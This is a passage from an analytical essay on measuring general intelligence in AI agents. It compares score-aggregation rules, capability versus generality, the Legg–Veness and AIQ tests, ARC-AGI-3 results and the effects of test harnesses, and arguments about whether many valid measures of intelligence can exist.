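The s's are an agent's n results, and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the results multiplied together. As p falls without limit it approaches the worst result. Fourati considers using the worst result as the score impractical because the score then changes only when the weakest ability improves.

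Fourati lists the scores of two models from autumn 2025 on 17 benchmarks. Which model ranks higher depends on the rule used to combine the scores.

| Rule | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| Benchmarks won | 13 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Worst score | 1.0 | 1.6 |

GPT-5.1 loses on the geometric mean because of one test, finding things on a computer screen, where it scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2. Without that test, it would lead by 46.2 to 42.7.

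The geometric mean has an advantage that Fourati doesn't discuss. Halving every model's score on one benchmark multiplies all their geometric means by the same factor, so the ranking can't change. The geometric mean doesn't need a common unit, but it needs a true zero on each benchmark, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth. GPT-5 had a zero for storing long-term memories, and its overall score was 58% using the average but 16% using the geometric mean. Replacing the zero with one thousandth instead would have roughly doubled the 16%.

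### Thresholds and difficulty

An evaluator can decide what counts as success in each world and count the successes instead of adding up results. Hernández-Orallo calls a policy acceptable if its expected result is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance for that task. The evaluator then doesn't have to compare a gain of 0.1 in one world with a gain of 0.1 in another, but still has to judge which levels of success are equally acceptable.

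Thresholds can exaggerate small differences. In one test used with dolphins and sea lions, the animal sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. Researchers often count 80% correct as success. Hernández-Orallo describes a program that can't count but checks random points on each panel and picks the panel where fewer of those points are black. It gets 87% right with 100 points per panel and 75% with 10, so one version passes and the other fails, though both use the same crude method.

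Even with agreed thresholds, breadth can be defined in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a classification based on an agent's minimum performance across tasks with one based on how many tasks the agent masters and how diverse they are.

Counting successes also gives failure on an easy task the same weight as failure on a hard one. Both models in Fourati's list scored worst on a set of very hard mathematics problems, so those scores are weak evidence of how uneven the models' abilities are. A fair judgement of breadth must account for difficulty. Hernández-Orallo defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable policy and check that it works.

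### Capability and generality

In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) uses difficulty to separate capability from generality, which a single score mixes together. Capability is roughly the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve, and generality is how consistently it solves tasks up to that difficulty. An agent with limited resources can't solve every task, but it can still be fully general if it solves all the easy ones before any hard ones.

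Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Then:

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: z = √(2m − Ψ²), where m = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

generality: γ = 1 / z

Capability is the area under the curve that shows success at each difficulty. The quantity m is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. For a given capability, m is smallest when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, in which case the spread is zero and generality is infinite. In the table, difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

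| Agent solves | Capability | m | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| Every task up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The first agent is weak but fully general. The other three are equally capable and differ only in generality.

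Capability and generality also differ in real data. Researchers gave 496 people 23 mazes of varying difficulty and found a correlation of 0.03 between capability and generality, so people's capability barely predicted their generality. (For these correlations, the researchers rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1.) Among 48 people who continued letter series, the correlation was 0.36. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable on the same series but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series but missed easy ones that followed another kind of rule.

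The correlation between capability and generality was 0.92 in a comparison of how well humans, monkeys and six neural networks recognised objects, but the tasks covered such a narrow range of difficulty that the set-up may have produced this result. Across 419 programs that classified iris flowers, one way of measuring difficulty gave a negative correlation. There is therefore good evidence that capability and generality can differ, but it doesn't show how closely they are usually linked.

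Hernández-Orallo suggests that limited resources can link them. In simulations, the correlation was 0.06 among unselected agents. It rose to 0.67 when the simulation kept agents that achieved high capability with little effort, since becoming capable takes the least effort when an agent solves the easy tasks first.

The formulas avoid comparing rewards but depend on the scale of difficulty. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 4 has a capability of 4, while one that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 has a capability of 5. If we replace each difficulty by its square root, the capabilities become 2 and about 1.6, so the first agent now ranks higher. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that capability changes with the scale and prefers scales whose units one can meaningfully add, such as bits. When difficulty is measured in bits, changing the reference machine shifts it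 by only a limited amount.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators of language models should measure generality and stop talking about intelligence. They point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, which is a good argument against relying on averages. But their formula for spread, which differs from Hernández-Orallo's, measures only how widely the successes lie around their own average difficulty. It gives the same generality to an agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and to one that solves only the tasks between 5 and 10, so it misses the distinction they wanted to capture.

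### A profile or a single number

An evaluator can also publish the separate results as a profile, such as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for S and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 for G. Someone who needs an agent for world 1 can then see that S is better, which neither the weighted total nor the worst case would show. Profiles are most useful when abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current AI systems as "jagged" because they do well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Fourati accepts that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the average together with stricter measures.

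A profile also lets readers apply their own weights. S has the higher weighted total whenever the weight of world 1 exceeds the weight of world 2 plus 1.25 times the weight of world 3. Two people who disagree about the weights can use this condition to see whether their disagreement affects the result.

The usual reply is that decisions often require one ranking. A company that can afford only one system has to pick one, and whoever picks from the profile weighs the results against each other, even without writing the weights down. A published formula at least lets others criticise the weights, but it doesn't make the choice objective. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) quotes earlier researchers who called the choice of method for merging rankings "crucial and at the same time highly subjective".

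Picking one system doesn't require ranking them all. Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the majority ranking if it is consistent. If it isn't, the evaluator should check whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator should report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let the user choose from it according to what the application needs. Of 80 datasets from a public collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking, and another 21 didn't but had one model that beat every other. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

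## Estimating a score for real agents

Nobody can add up results from infinitely many worlds, or compute the exact complexity of even one of them, so a tester who wants to score a real agent has to use a limited set of tasks instead. Early testers generated small worlds by computer, while later ones mostly use tasks that people designed.

### Drawing worlds at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, treat the sum the way a pollster treats an election. They draw a random sample of programs, let the agent play in the world that each program computes, and average the results:

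estimated score = (1/N) × Σ V(π, p), summed over the N programs drawn

V(π, p) is the total reward that agent π collects in one trial with program p. The formula has no weights because drawing programs at random already weights them by length. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, a program that is one bit longer comes up half as often.

The three worlds for the specialist S and the generalist G have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. In 1,600 draws, world 1 should come up about 400 times, world 2 about 200 times and world 3 about 100 times. The other 900 draws produce other worlds, where we assume both agents earn nothing. S then earns 360 + 40 + 10 = 410, an average of 0.256, and G averages 0.238, the same scores that the full formula gave.

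Under this method, every program that computes a world adds to its weight, so nobody has to find the shortest one, though it adds the most. By comparison, working out the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for Hernández-Orallo's C-test required running over two trillion programs.

Sampling adds its own error. S and G differ by only 0.019, so a small sample could easily put them in the wrong order. If each agent gets its own random programs, it takes about 2,460 programs per agent before the gap is twice the standard error. If both agents face the same programs, about 860 are enough, because neither can get an easier set than the other. Legg and Veness compare agents this way. They also sample more from the kinds of program where results vary most, which makes the test about four times faster.

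### A very small reference machine

The reference machine in this test is BF, a programming language with eight instructions. A BF program moves along a tape of numbers, raises or lowers the number at its current position, reads input, writes output and repeats instructions in loops. Legg and Veness add a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that worlds can involve chance. In each round, the machine puts the agent's past actions on an input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation.

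A tester can treat programs that never stop much like programs that take too long. Legg and Veness allow 1,000 computing steps per round and discard any program that exceeds the limit, so a world that needs 2,000 steps per round is left out of the score, however short its program is. They also end the round as soon as a program tries to write more output than the test needs. About 90% of programs then finish in time. Raising the limit had no measurable effect on the results, so excluding these slow worlds seems harmless for the agents in this test.

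The test also omits Legg and Hutter's requirement that total reward never exceed 1, because there is no way to tell whether an arbitrary program meets it. Instead, it uses trials of a fixed length and counts every round equally. Discounting would have worked too, but it gives the least weight to late rounds, when the agent has learned the most.

The first bit of each program determines whether the machine reverses the sign of every reward. Since both versions are equally likely, an agent that acts at random scores zero on average, a baseline that Hernández-Orallo and the computer scientist David Dowe had suggested. Alexander and Hutter later used POS and NEG bits for the same purpose in theoretical work. Legg and Veness run every program with and without the reversal, which also reduces the sampling error.

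### The agents and their order

Legg and Veness tested six agents. With trials of 100,000 rounds, they finished in the order they had expected, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much reward each action leads to after each observation |
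| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for a later reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ) and adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a limited model of the world and plans by simulating random futures |

MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI, so its first place is encouraging for the theory behind the measure. But it came first only in long trials. Its model takes a long time to learn, and attempts to make it score as well in shorter trials failed. The other agents kept the same relative order at every trial length. Which agent counts as the most intelligent therefore depends on how much experience the tester allows, even though the formula has no term for it.

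Legg and Veness then tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, gave the agents longer observations, swapped the positions of reward and observation, and added discounting. The larger settings slowed learning for every agent, but the results were otherwise much the same. More planning always raised MC-AIXI's score. More memory stopped helping it at a depth of about eight, though the error bars are too wide to be sure.

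This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because every variation still runs on BF. Hibbard objected that a different machine could reverse the ranking, and swapping two cells on a tape hardly tests that. Legg and Veness admit that they have only one data point, but they take some comfort in not having picked BF for its results, since it was the first and only machine they tried. However, they searched for the best settings for every agent except the random one, so the scores show what these algorithms can do after tuning on the same test.

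Nearly 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five produced dull worlds. By 30 symbols, many worlds looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. Programs of 20 symbols or more carried a significant share of the weight, so the score didn't depend only on very simple worlds.

### People against a simple learning algorithm

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that people could take as well. In 2010 they proposed the "anytime" intelligence test, meant for any kind of test-taker, fast or slow, weak or brilliant. It gives the test-taker more complex worlds after success and simpler ones after failure. A tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

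The ANYNT project in Spain built the first prototypes of universal intelligence tests. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) examines whether they worked. By the thesis's criteria, a test should give coherent results for a standard AI algorithm, and the gap it measures between people and the algorithm should match the real difference in their intelligence. The algorithm was Q-learning, the basic method behind three of the agents in the table above.

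The worlds in these experiments had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them. A fixed random path determined which state gave a reward and which gave a punishment. The researchers estimated each world's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, a file-compression program, and measuring the length of the result.

People did no better than Q-learning. Hardly anyone would call a small table of numbers as intelligent as a person, so under the project's second requirement, the test was at fault. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds had a simple random structure that suits algorithms. This is plausible, because a program can keep exact records of nine states, while a person's knowledge of objects, causes and other people is useless in them. Insa Cabrera's proposals for later versions include a better match of complexity, tasks with social behaviour, and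 more reliable results.

If researchers check a test against their expectations, accepting the results that agree and blaming the test for the others, they can't learn from it who is more intelligent. Legg and Veness have the same problem, because their main evidence is that the agents finished in the expected order. They concede that experiments can show that nothing goes obviously wrong with an intelligence test, but can't confirm that the test is correct.

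### Mapping tests that already exist

Another drawback of random programs is that developers can't learn what to improve from a low score in a world that nobody can describe. Pereyda and Holder (2025) criticize the early tests for this in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* and add that random sampling seldom produces a complex world. They instead start from tests that researchers already use and measure two things about them.

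The first is complexity. They train many neural networks of different sizes on a test and record the smallest one that reaches each level of performance. The test's complexity is the area under the curve of smallest size against performance. Legg and Hutter would call this difficulty, because it depends on how complex a good solution is, not on the length of the test's description.

Pereyda and Holder added duplicate images to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A measure based on entropy, or information content, rose with every copy, although the task had not become harder. A measure based on network size stayed the same.

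The second quantity is how much two tests differ. Pereyda and Holder mix the tests in varying proportions and train a system on each mixture. If performance on the mixtures lies on a straight line between the results for the separate tests, the tests are similar. They measure dissimilarity as the area between that line and the actual results. The dissimilarity between MNIST and itself, which should be zero, was 0.00017. Between MNIST and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was 0.018.

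Each test then becomes a point in space. Its distance from the origin is its complexity, and its direction depends on how much it differs from the other tests. To score an agent, Pereyda and Holder multiply each point's distance from the origin by the agent's performance on that test, which ranges from 0 to 1. The agent's AIQ is the volume of the shape that the resulting points and the origin enclose.

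Suppose the three worlds of S and G were tests with complexities of 2, 3 and 4, all at right angles to each other. The enclosed shape is then a pyramid with a volume of one sixth of the product of its three edges:

S: (2 × 0.9) × (3 × 0.2) × (4 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.072

G: (2 × 0.5) × (3 × 0.6) × (4 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.72

G scores ten times as much as S. The ratio would be the same with any complexities, because they multiply both scores by the same factor. The same is true of the angles, as long as there are as many independent directions as tests. In that case the ranking depends only on the product of the results, as it does with the geometric mean. The measurements of complexity and dissimilarity affect the ranking only if the tests overlap enough to fit into fewer dimensions. An agent that fails completely at the only test in some direction gets a volume of zero.

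Pereyda and Holder present their suite as a proof of concept. It has four sets of images and two versions of a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and they say that most of these are trivial for modern systems. The dissimilarity they compute between two tests also depends on which networks they train, so other learning methods could produce a different map.

### A test that people find easy

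Unlike the Spanish prototypes, the *ARC-AGI-3* benchmark uses worlds built around knowledge that nearly all people share, such as the fact that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim.

To find out which environments people could solve, the designers paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidates, in 2,893 attempts. An environment qualified only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the benchmark is based on this rule, so it doesn't imply that any one person can solve every environment. The rule also means that the choice of environments already favours human abilities.

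The average person would score below 100%, partly because the human figure for each level comes only from people who finished it. The formula also squares the ratio of this figure to the number of moves taken, so someone who finishes every level with 25% more moves than the human figure scores 64%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level environment, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so someone who matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gives up scores 40%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public environments.

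*ARC-AGI-3* gives most weight to the levels that need everything the player has learned so far, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives most weight to simple worlds.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest results, from December. Claude Opus 5's score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

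| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

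The two columns differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it retains only the notes it selects. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls a "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

OpenAI argued in July that the standard setup at the time was lowering its models' scores. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

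In a reply reported by The Decoder, Chollet rejects software written for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. This is reasonable, because using the same setup for every model makes them easier to compare but can handicap a model trained to work differently.

On Legg and Hutter's measure, the model with its reasoning preserved and the model with only its notes are two agents because they choose different actions, so each has its own score and there is no single "real" one. Buyers and journalists still talk about one model, so it matters to them which setup a score comes from. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score comes from the adapted setup and the second from the standard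 one. In the standard setup, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The headline gives too much credit to the harness, the software around the model. Constantin's strongest evidence for it is a run with the reasoning effort set to none, in which GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, against 62.7% with maximum effort in the standard setup. But GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two advantages in OpenAI's own test and scored only 38.3%, on public environments that are easier than the private ones. The adapter helped GPT-6 Astra so much because the model could use what it remembered.

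The setup can also change which model ranks first. In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 31 points. Comparing each model's highest reported score would put Gemini ahead by 16 points, but only because the table has no adapted score for Claude.

A higher score doesn't have to cost more, either. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while its run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%. The model needed fewer moves when it thought harder about each one, so ARC Prize called it fewer times. With the adapter, the 99.9% run cost $18,817. The benchmark's score counts only moves, but in these runs, a model that used fewer moves usually cost less to run.

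### Software built for the test

A setup designed around particular games can produce a high score that doesn't carry over to others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes software that researchers were paid to build around a few public environments and that was then tried on others. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one environment, but in another environment the model scored 0% with and without it.

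That is why the official leaderboard uses private environments instead of the 25 public ones. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. Their 99% comes from the public set. When the first model scored below 80 on a game, they also reran the game with a second model and kept the better result, which raises a score even if the second model is no better.

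Specialised systems have since done well on hidden games too. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition, which ran without internet access, with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The team had also won the 2025 trial competition, with 12.58%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a freely available model, one graphics card and nine hours. The agent tests guesses about a game with short series of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Frieder attributes the result to many small design choices rather than any single one. The score is hard to interpret as a measure of the model, since part of the ability came from the people who designed the system around it.

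Once a system scores 100%, the test also stops being useful for comparing the best systems, at least in the adapted setup. ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Legg and Veness's test avoids this problem because a tester can always draw more programs, but an outsider can't tell by looking at those programs whether they are worth doing well in.

### One ability or several

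OpenAI found it puzzling that GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. The settings explain only part of the gap, so it is unclear whether results on different tests reflect one underlying ability.

Psychologists study this in people with factor analysis. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single number per person, the common factor, can account for much of the variation in all the scores. Researchers can apply the same method to AI models, but the answer depends heavily on which models they include. Here are four invented ones:

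| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 20 | 30 |
| Small B | 30 | 20 |
| Large A | 80 | 90 |
| Large B | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and writing is 0.95, and one common factor accounts for 97% of the variation. But of the two large models, the one that is better at mathematics is worse at writing. The common factor in this example measures little more than size, so it would summarize progress over several years well but would not help someone choose between the two large models.

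A strong common factor would also be a problem for Pereyda and Holder's measure, because if all their tests measured the same ability, the points would lie on one line and every agent's AIQ would be zero. They assume several dimensions, citing research on people that suggests eight to ten broad kinds of intelligence and possibly as many as twenty. The abilities of AI models may not divide up the same way, because they depend on training data as well as model size.

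### What to publish with a score

A reader can interpret a score only if the tester states the choices behind it:

- **Tasks:** where they come from, how much each one counts, and whether developers could have practised on them or on similar ones.
- **Goals:** what the tester told the agent about the aim and the scoring.
- **Agent:** the exact model, its instructions and tools, and what it remembers between steps.
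- **Resources:** the reasoning effort, the limits on moves and time, the cost, and the number of attempts or settings behind the reported result.
- **Combination:** the formula, any caps, the treatment of unfinished tasks, the human baseline and the margin of error.

Four checks then show whether a ranking is robust:

- **A second reference machine.** S beats G on one machine and loses on another. Legg and Veness could repeat their test in a language unlike BF. For a benchmark without an explicit machine, the nearest equivalent is to present the same tasks in a different format.
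- **Another weighting.** Suppose one agent matches the human figure on the first three of five levels in every *ARC-AGI-3* environment, and another does so on all five levels in 45% of the environments but finishes nothing elsewhere. The second wins by 45% to 40%. If all levels counted equally, the first would win by 60% to 45%.
- **Another setup.** Every model should run in both the common setup and the one its developer recommends, and comparisons should stay within one setup.
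- **New tasks.** The tester should repeat the comparison on tasks that nobody had seen when they built the agents or chose the settings.

If the order changes under any of these checks, the tester should publish both orders and say which choice reversed them.

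## How many valid measures there can be

When two careful tests put the same agents in opposite orders, one possible response is that both orders are right, because intelligence has many valid measures. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A measure of intelligence is valid if it meets stated conditions for capturing what people mean by the word.
2. Infinitely many ways of weighting the worlds meet those conditions.
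3. Some of these weightings put the same two agents in opposite orders.
4. No fact that everyone must accept singles out one of the weightings.

If all four are true, some questions about which of two agents is more intelligent have no single answer.

### Conditions for a valid measure

Legg and Hutter say a measure should describe something one can reasonably call intelligence, and a high score should imply a powerful and flexible agent. The measure should give each agent a number that doesn't depend on the other agents, work for everything from the simplest learner to AIXI, and cover every well-defined kind of problem. It should also be formal, practical, objective, free of bias towards any culture or species, and built on concepts that new technology won't change.

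Most of these conditions do little to narrow the choice of weights. Any positive weighting of all computable worlds gives each agent a number and covers the same agents and problems. Objectivity, freedom from bias and practicality are harder to satisfy. Legg and Hutter write that their measure doesn't depend on subjective criteria, but in the same list they concede that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They also concede that nobody can use the measure directly as a test. No measure is valid if it must meet all their conditions strictly, but many are if meeting them to a reasonable degree is enough.

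The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a more flexible standard for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. Joseph Chen applies it to six definitions of intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for finding laws and making predictions) and as simple as the other three criteria allow. The similarity can be loose. Zoologists, for example, replaced a broad everyday concept of fish that included whales and seals with a narrower, more useful one. But defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact and simple and still fail, because it is too far from the everyday concept.

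The table gives Chen's main findings on two of the definitions.

| Criterion | Intelligence as maximising reward | Intelligence as success in many environments |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Poor: a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes to wash them again would count as intelligent | Too broad: it takes in bacteria and other simple organisms that adapt well |
| Exactness | "Reward" means different things for people and machines | Good, if testers measure how far success extends to new tasks |
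| Fruitfulness | Hard to compare people with machines, since a person may prefer enjoying a game to scoring well | Nobody can test every environment |
| Simplicity | Among the best | Very good |

Not all of these objections apply to Legg and Hutter's measure. It gives scores instead of sorting things into intelligent and unintelligent, so a bacterium can have a very low score. It also values an agent by its total reward, so a child who waits for more marshmallows scores higher than one who eats a single marshmallow now. This answers Chen's objection that measuring reward favours greedy agents. Chen's follow-up objection is better, because nobody can tell from the total alone whether the child planned ahead or just wasn't hungry. Testing the child in many different situations would help distinguish the two.

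Carnap thought it made sense to ask whether one such replacement is more satisfactory than another, but little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. Chen still looks for a single best definition, and settles on the ability to predict the future combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Carnap's method doesn't guarantee that there will be one, because one definition may be more exact and another closer to ordinary usage. When Carnap applied it to probability, he arrived at two concepts: the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. He held that no broader concept covers both.

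### Counting weightings and counting orders

Even one reference machine allows infinitely many weightings. Legg and Hutter halve a world's weight for each extra bit of complexity, but dividing by 2.1 or 3 would also keep the total weight finite. Carnap would let simplicity break the tie, which favours halving but still doesn't select a reference machine.

Infinitely many formulas don't have to give infinitely many answers. For two agents there are only three possible results: the first leads, the second leads, or they tie. The specialist S leads the generalist G exactly when

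0.4 × w₁ > 0.4 × w₂ + 0.5 × w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of the three worlds, rescaled to add up to 1. One can draw all such weightings as a triangle with a corner for each world, where a point close to a corner gives that world most of the weight. S and G tie along a straight line. Starting from corner 1, the line crosses one side of the triangle halfway along and the other side four ninths of the way along. It therefore cuts off 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9 of the area, and S leads in that part. G leads in the remaining 7/9.

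This doesn't make G the better candidate, because treating equal areas as equally important already assigns weights to the weightings, and adding one requirement can reverse the majority.

| Weightings allowed | Share on which S leads |
|---|---|
| All | 2/9, or 22% |
| World 1 counts at least as much as world 2, and world 2 at least as much as world 3 | 12/17, or 71% |
| World 1 counts at least twice as much as world 2, and world 2 at least twice as much as world 3 | 100% |

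The last row covers Legg and Hutter's weights on the first reference machine and every steeper rate on that machine. S is therefore ahead on infinitely many measures.

With more agents, the number of possible orders grows quickly but stays finite. Ten agents can finish in 3,628,800 different orders without ties, but different weightings of the same three worlds can produce at most 916 of these. Each of the 45 pairs of agents ties along one line, and 45 lines cut a plane into at most 1,036 pieces. If A ties with B and B ties with C, A also ties with C, so the three lines for any three agents meet at one point. This removes one piece for each of the 120 groups of three, which leaves 916.

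### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Different weightings would at least agree on a clear case, in which one agent does at least as well as another in every world and better in some. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy beats it in this way. Leike and Hutter prove that if all computable worlds count, every policy is Pareto optimal, including the policy of doing nothing. The proof starts by assuming the opposite:

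1. Suppose policy A earns at least as much as policy B in every world, and more in one of them.
2. In that one world, there must be a history after which A and B choose different actions while some reward is still at stake.
3. Now build a new world that replays this history, whatever the agent does. It then checks the agent's next action. If the action is the one B would choose, the agent gets full reward forever. Otherwise it gets nothing.
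4. A and B earn the same during the replay, and B earns more afterwards. So A doesn't do at least as well as B in every world, which contradicts the assumption.

The new world is computable even if B is not, because its program needs to contain only a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call these worlds "buddy environments" because each one protects a policy from its rivals. They need only finitely many states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller collections of worlds.

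For example, a buddy environment for the stubborn player from the Two Coins Game shows two heads in each of the first twenty rounds. If the player guesses 1 in round 21, the environment rewards it forever. The counting player has noticed all the heads, so it guesses 2 and gets nothing.

It follows that if two policies earn different amounts in some world, some universal weightings favour one policy and some favour the other, since an evaluator can put nearly all the weight on a world where the favoured policy does better. Suppose B leads A by 0.2 in a world with a share s of the total weight. A can lead by at most 1 in the other worlds, so B's overall lead is at least 0.2s − (1 − s), which is positive once s exceeds 5/6. The same method puts A ahead if the evaluator chooses a world where A does better.

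This proves that universal weightings can disagree about almost any pair of agents, but not that valid measures do, because a weighting that puts most of its weight on worlds where players are punished for noticing a pattern is far from what people mean by intelligence. S and G are better evidence that valid measures disagree. Their order reverses when one world's description becomes a bit longer and another's a bit shorter, and neither set of weights looks rigged.

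### What the invariance theorem still guarantees

The invariance theorem does very little to rule out such reversals. If switching machines changes complexities by at most 10 bits, each agent's score can still change by a factor of up to 1,024. The leader is therefore certain to stay ahead only if its score is more than 1,024 × 1,024 (about a million) times the other agent's.

Two agents' scores probably never differ by that much. A world that always gives full reward should have a short program. If that program takes at most 20 bits, every agent scores at least 1/1,048,576. No agent can score above 1, so no score can be more than 1,048,576 times another, and the guarantee would never apply.

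Ten bits is also optimistic for some machines. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains that a large language model can serve as a reference machine if it always continues the same text in the same way. Worlds that people can describe in a sentence might then have short programs, which would suit a test about ordinary tasks. But a small machine would presumably need the model's billions of parameters, or a recipe for producing them, to imitate the model, so the theorem's guarantee would be even weaker.

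### Beliefs, existence and values

Choosing a weighting involves assumptions about what to believe (epistemic), what exists (ontological), and what matters (evaluative). Separating them helps because evidence may settle a disagreement about beliefs but usually not one about values.

**Epistemic assumptions.** Legg and Hutter take their weights from what an agent should believe before it has seen anything. An evaluator could instead use their own beliefs about where the agent will end up. If the evaluator then learns that the agent will work only in world 2, G overtakes S, although neither agent has changed. Using the evaluator's beliefs makes sense for predicting which agent will be more useful, but it would be odd to say that G became more intelligent because the evaluator learned something. Using an ideal reasoner's beliefs before any evidence avoids this problem, but then evidence cannot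 show which starting beliefs are right.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski write that they know of no serious reason to think simple worlds are more likely than complex ones. They cite a defence of Occam's razor that treats it as a practical aid to learning and doesn't assume the truth is simple. That defence could justify rewarding agents that use the razor well, but it doesn't make the weights probabilities.

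Dominitz and Manski also treat the weighted average as only one of several reasonable criteria. Decision theorists agree that one should first discard every dominated option, meaning one for which some alternative does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. They disagree on the next step, which could be to choose the option with the best weighted average, the best worst-case result, or the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best available result in a given world.

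| Criterion | S | G | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total, first weights | 0.256 | 0.238 | S |
| Worst result | 0.1 | 0.5 | G |
| Maximum regret | 0.5 | 0.4 | G |

S has the larger maximum regret because it earns 0.5 less than G in world 3, while G earns at most 0.4 less than S in any world. Decision theory doesn't treat any of these criteria as more intelligent than the others.

If every computable world is possible, the theorem on Pareto optimality means that the first step discards nothing. Every agent's worst result is 0. Every agent's maximum regret is as high as possible, because some world gives reward only for a long password that the agent is very unlikely to enter. Only the weighted average still distinguishes between agents, which is a real advantage. To use the other criteria, someone first has to shorten the list of possible worlds.

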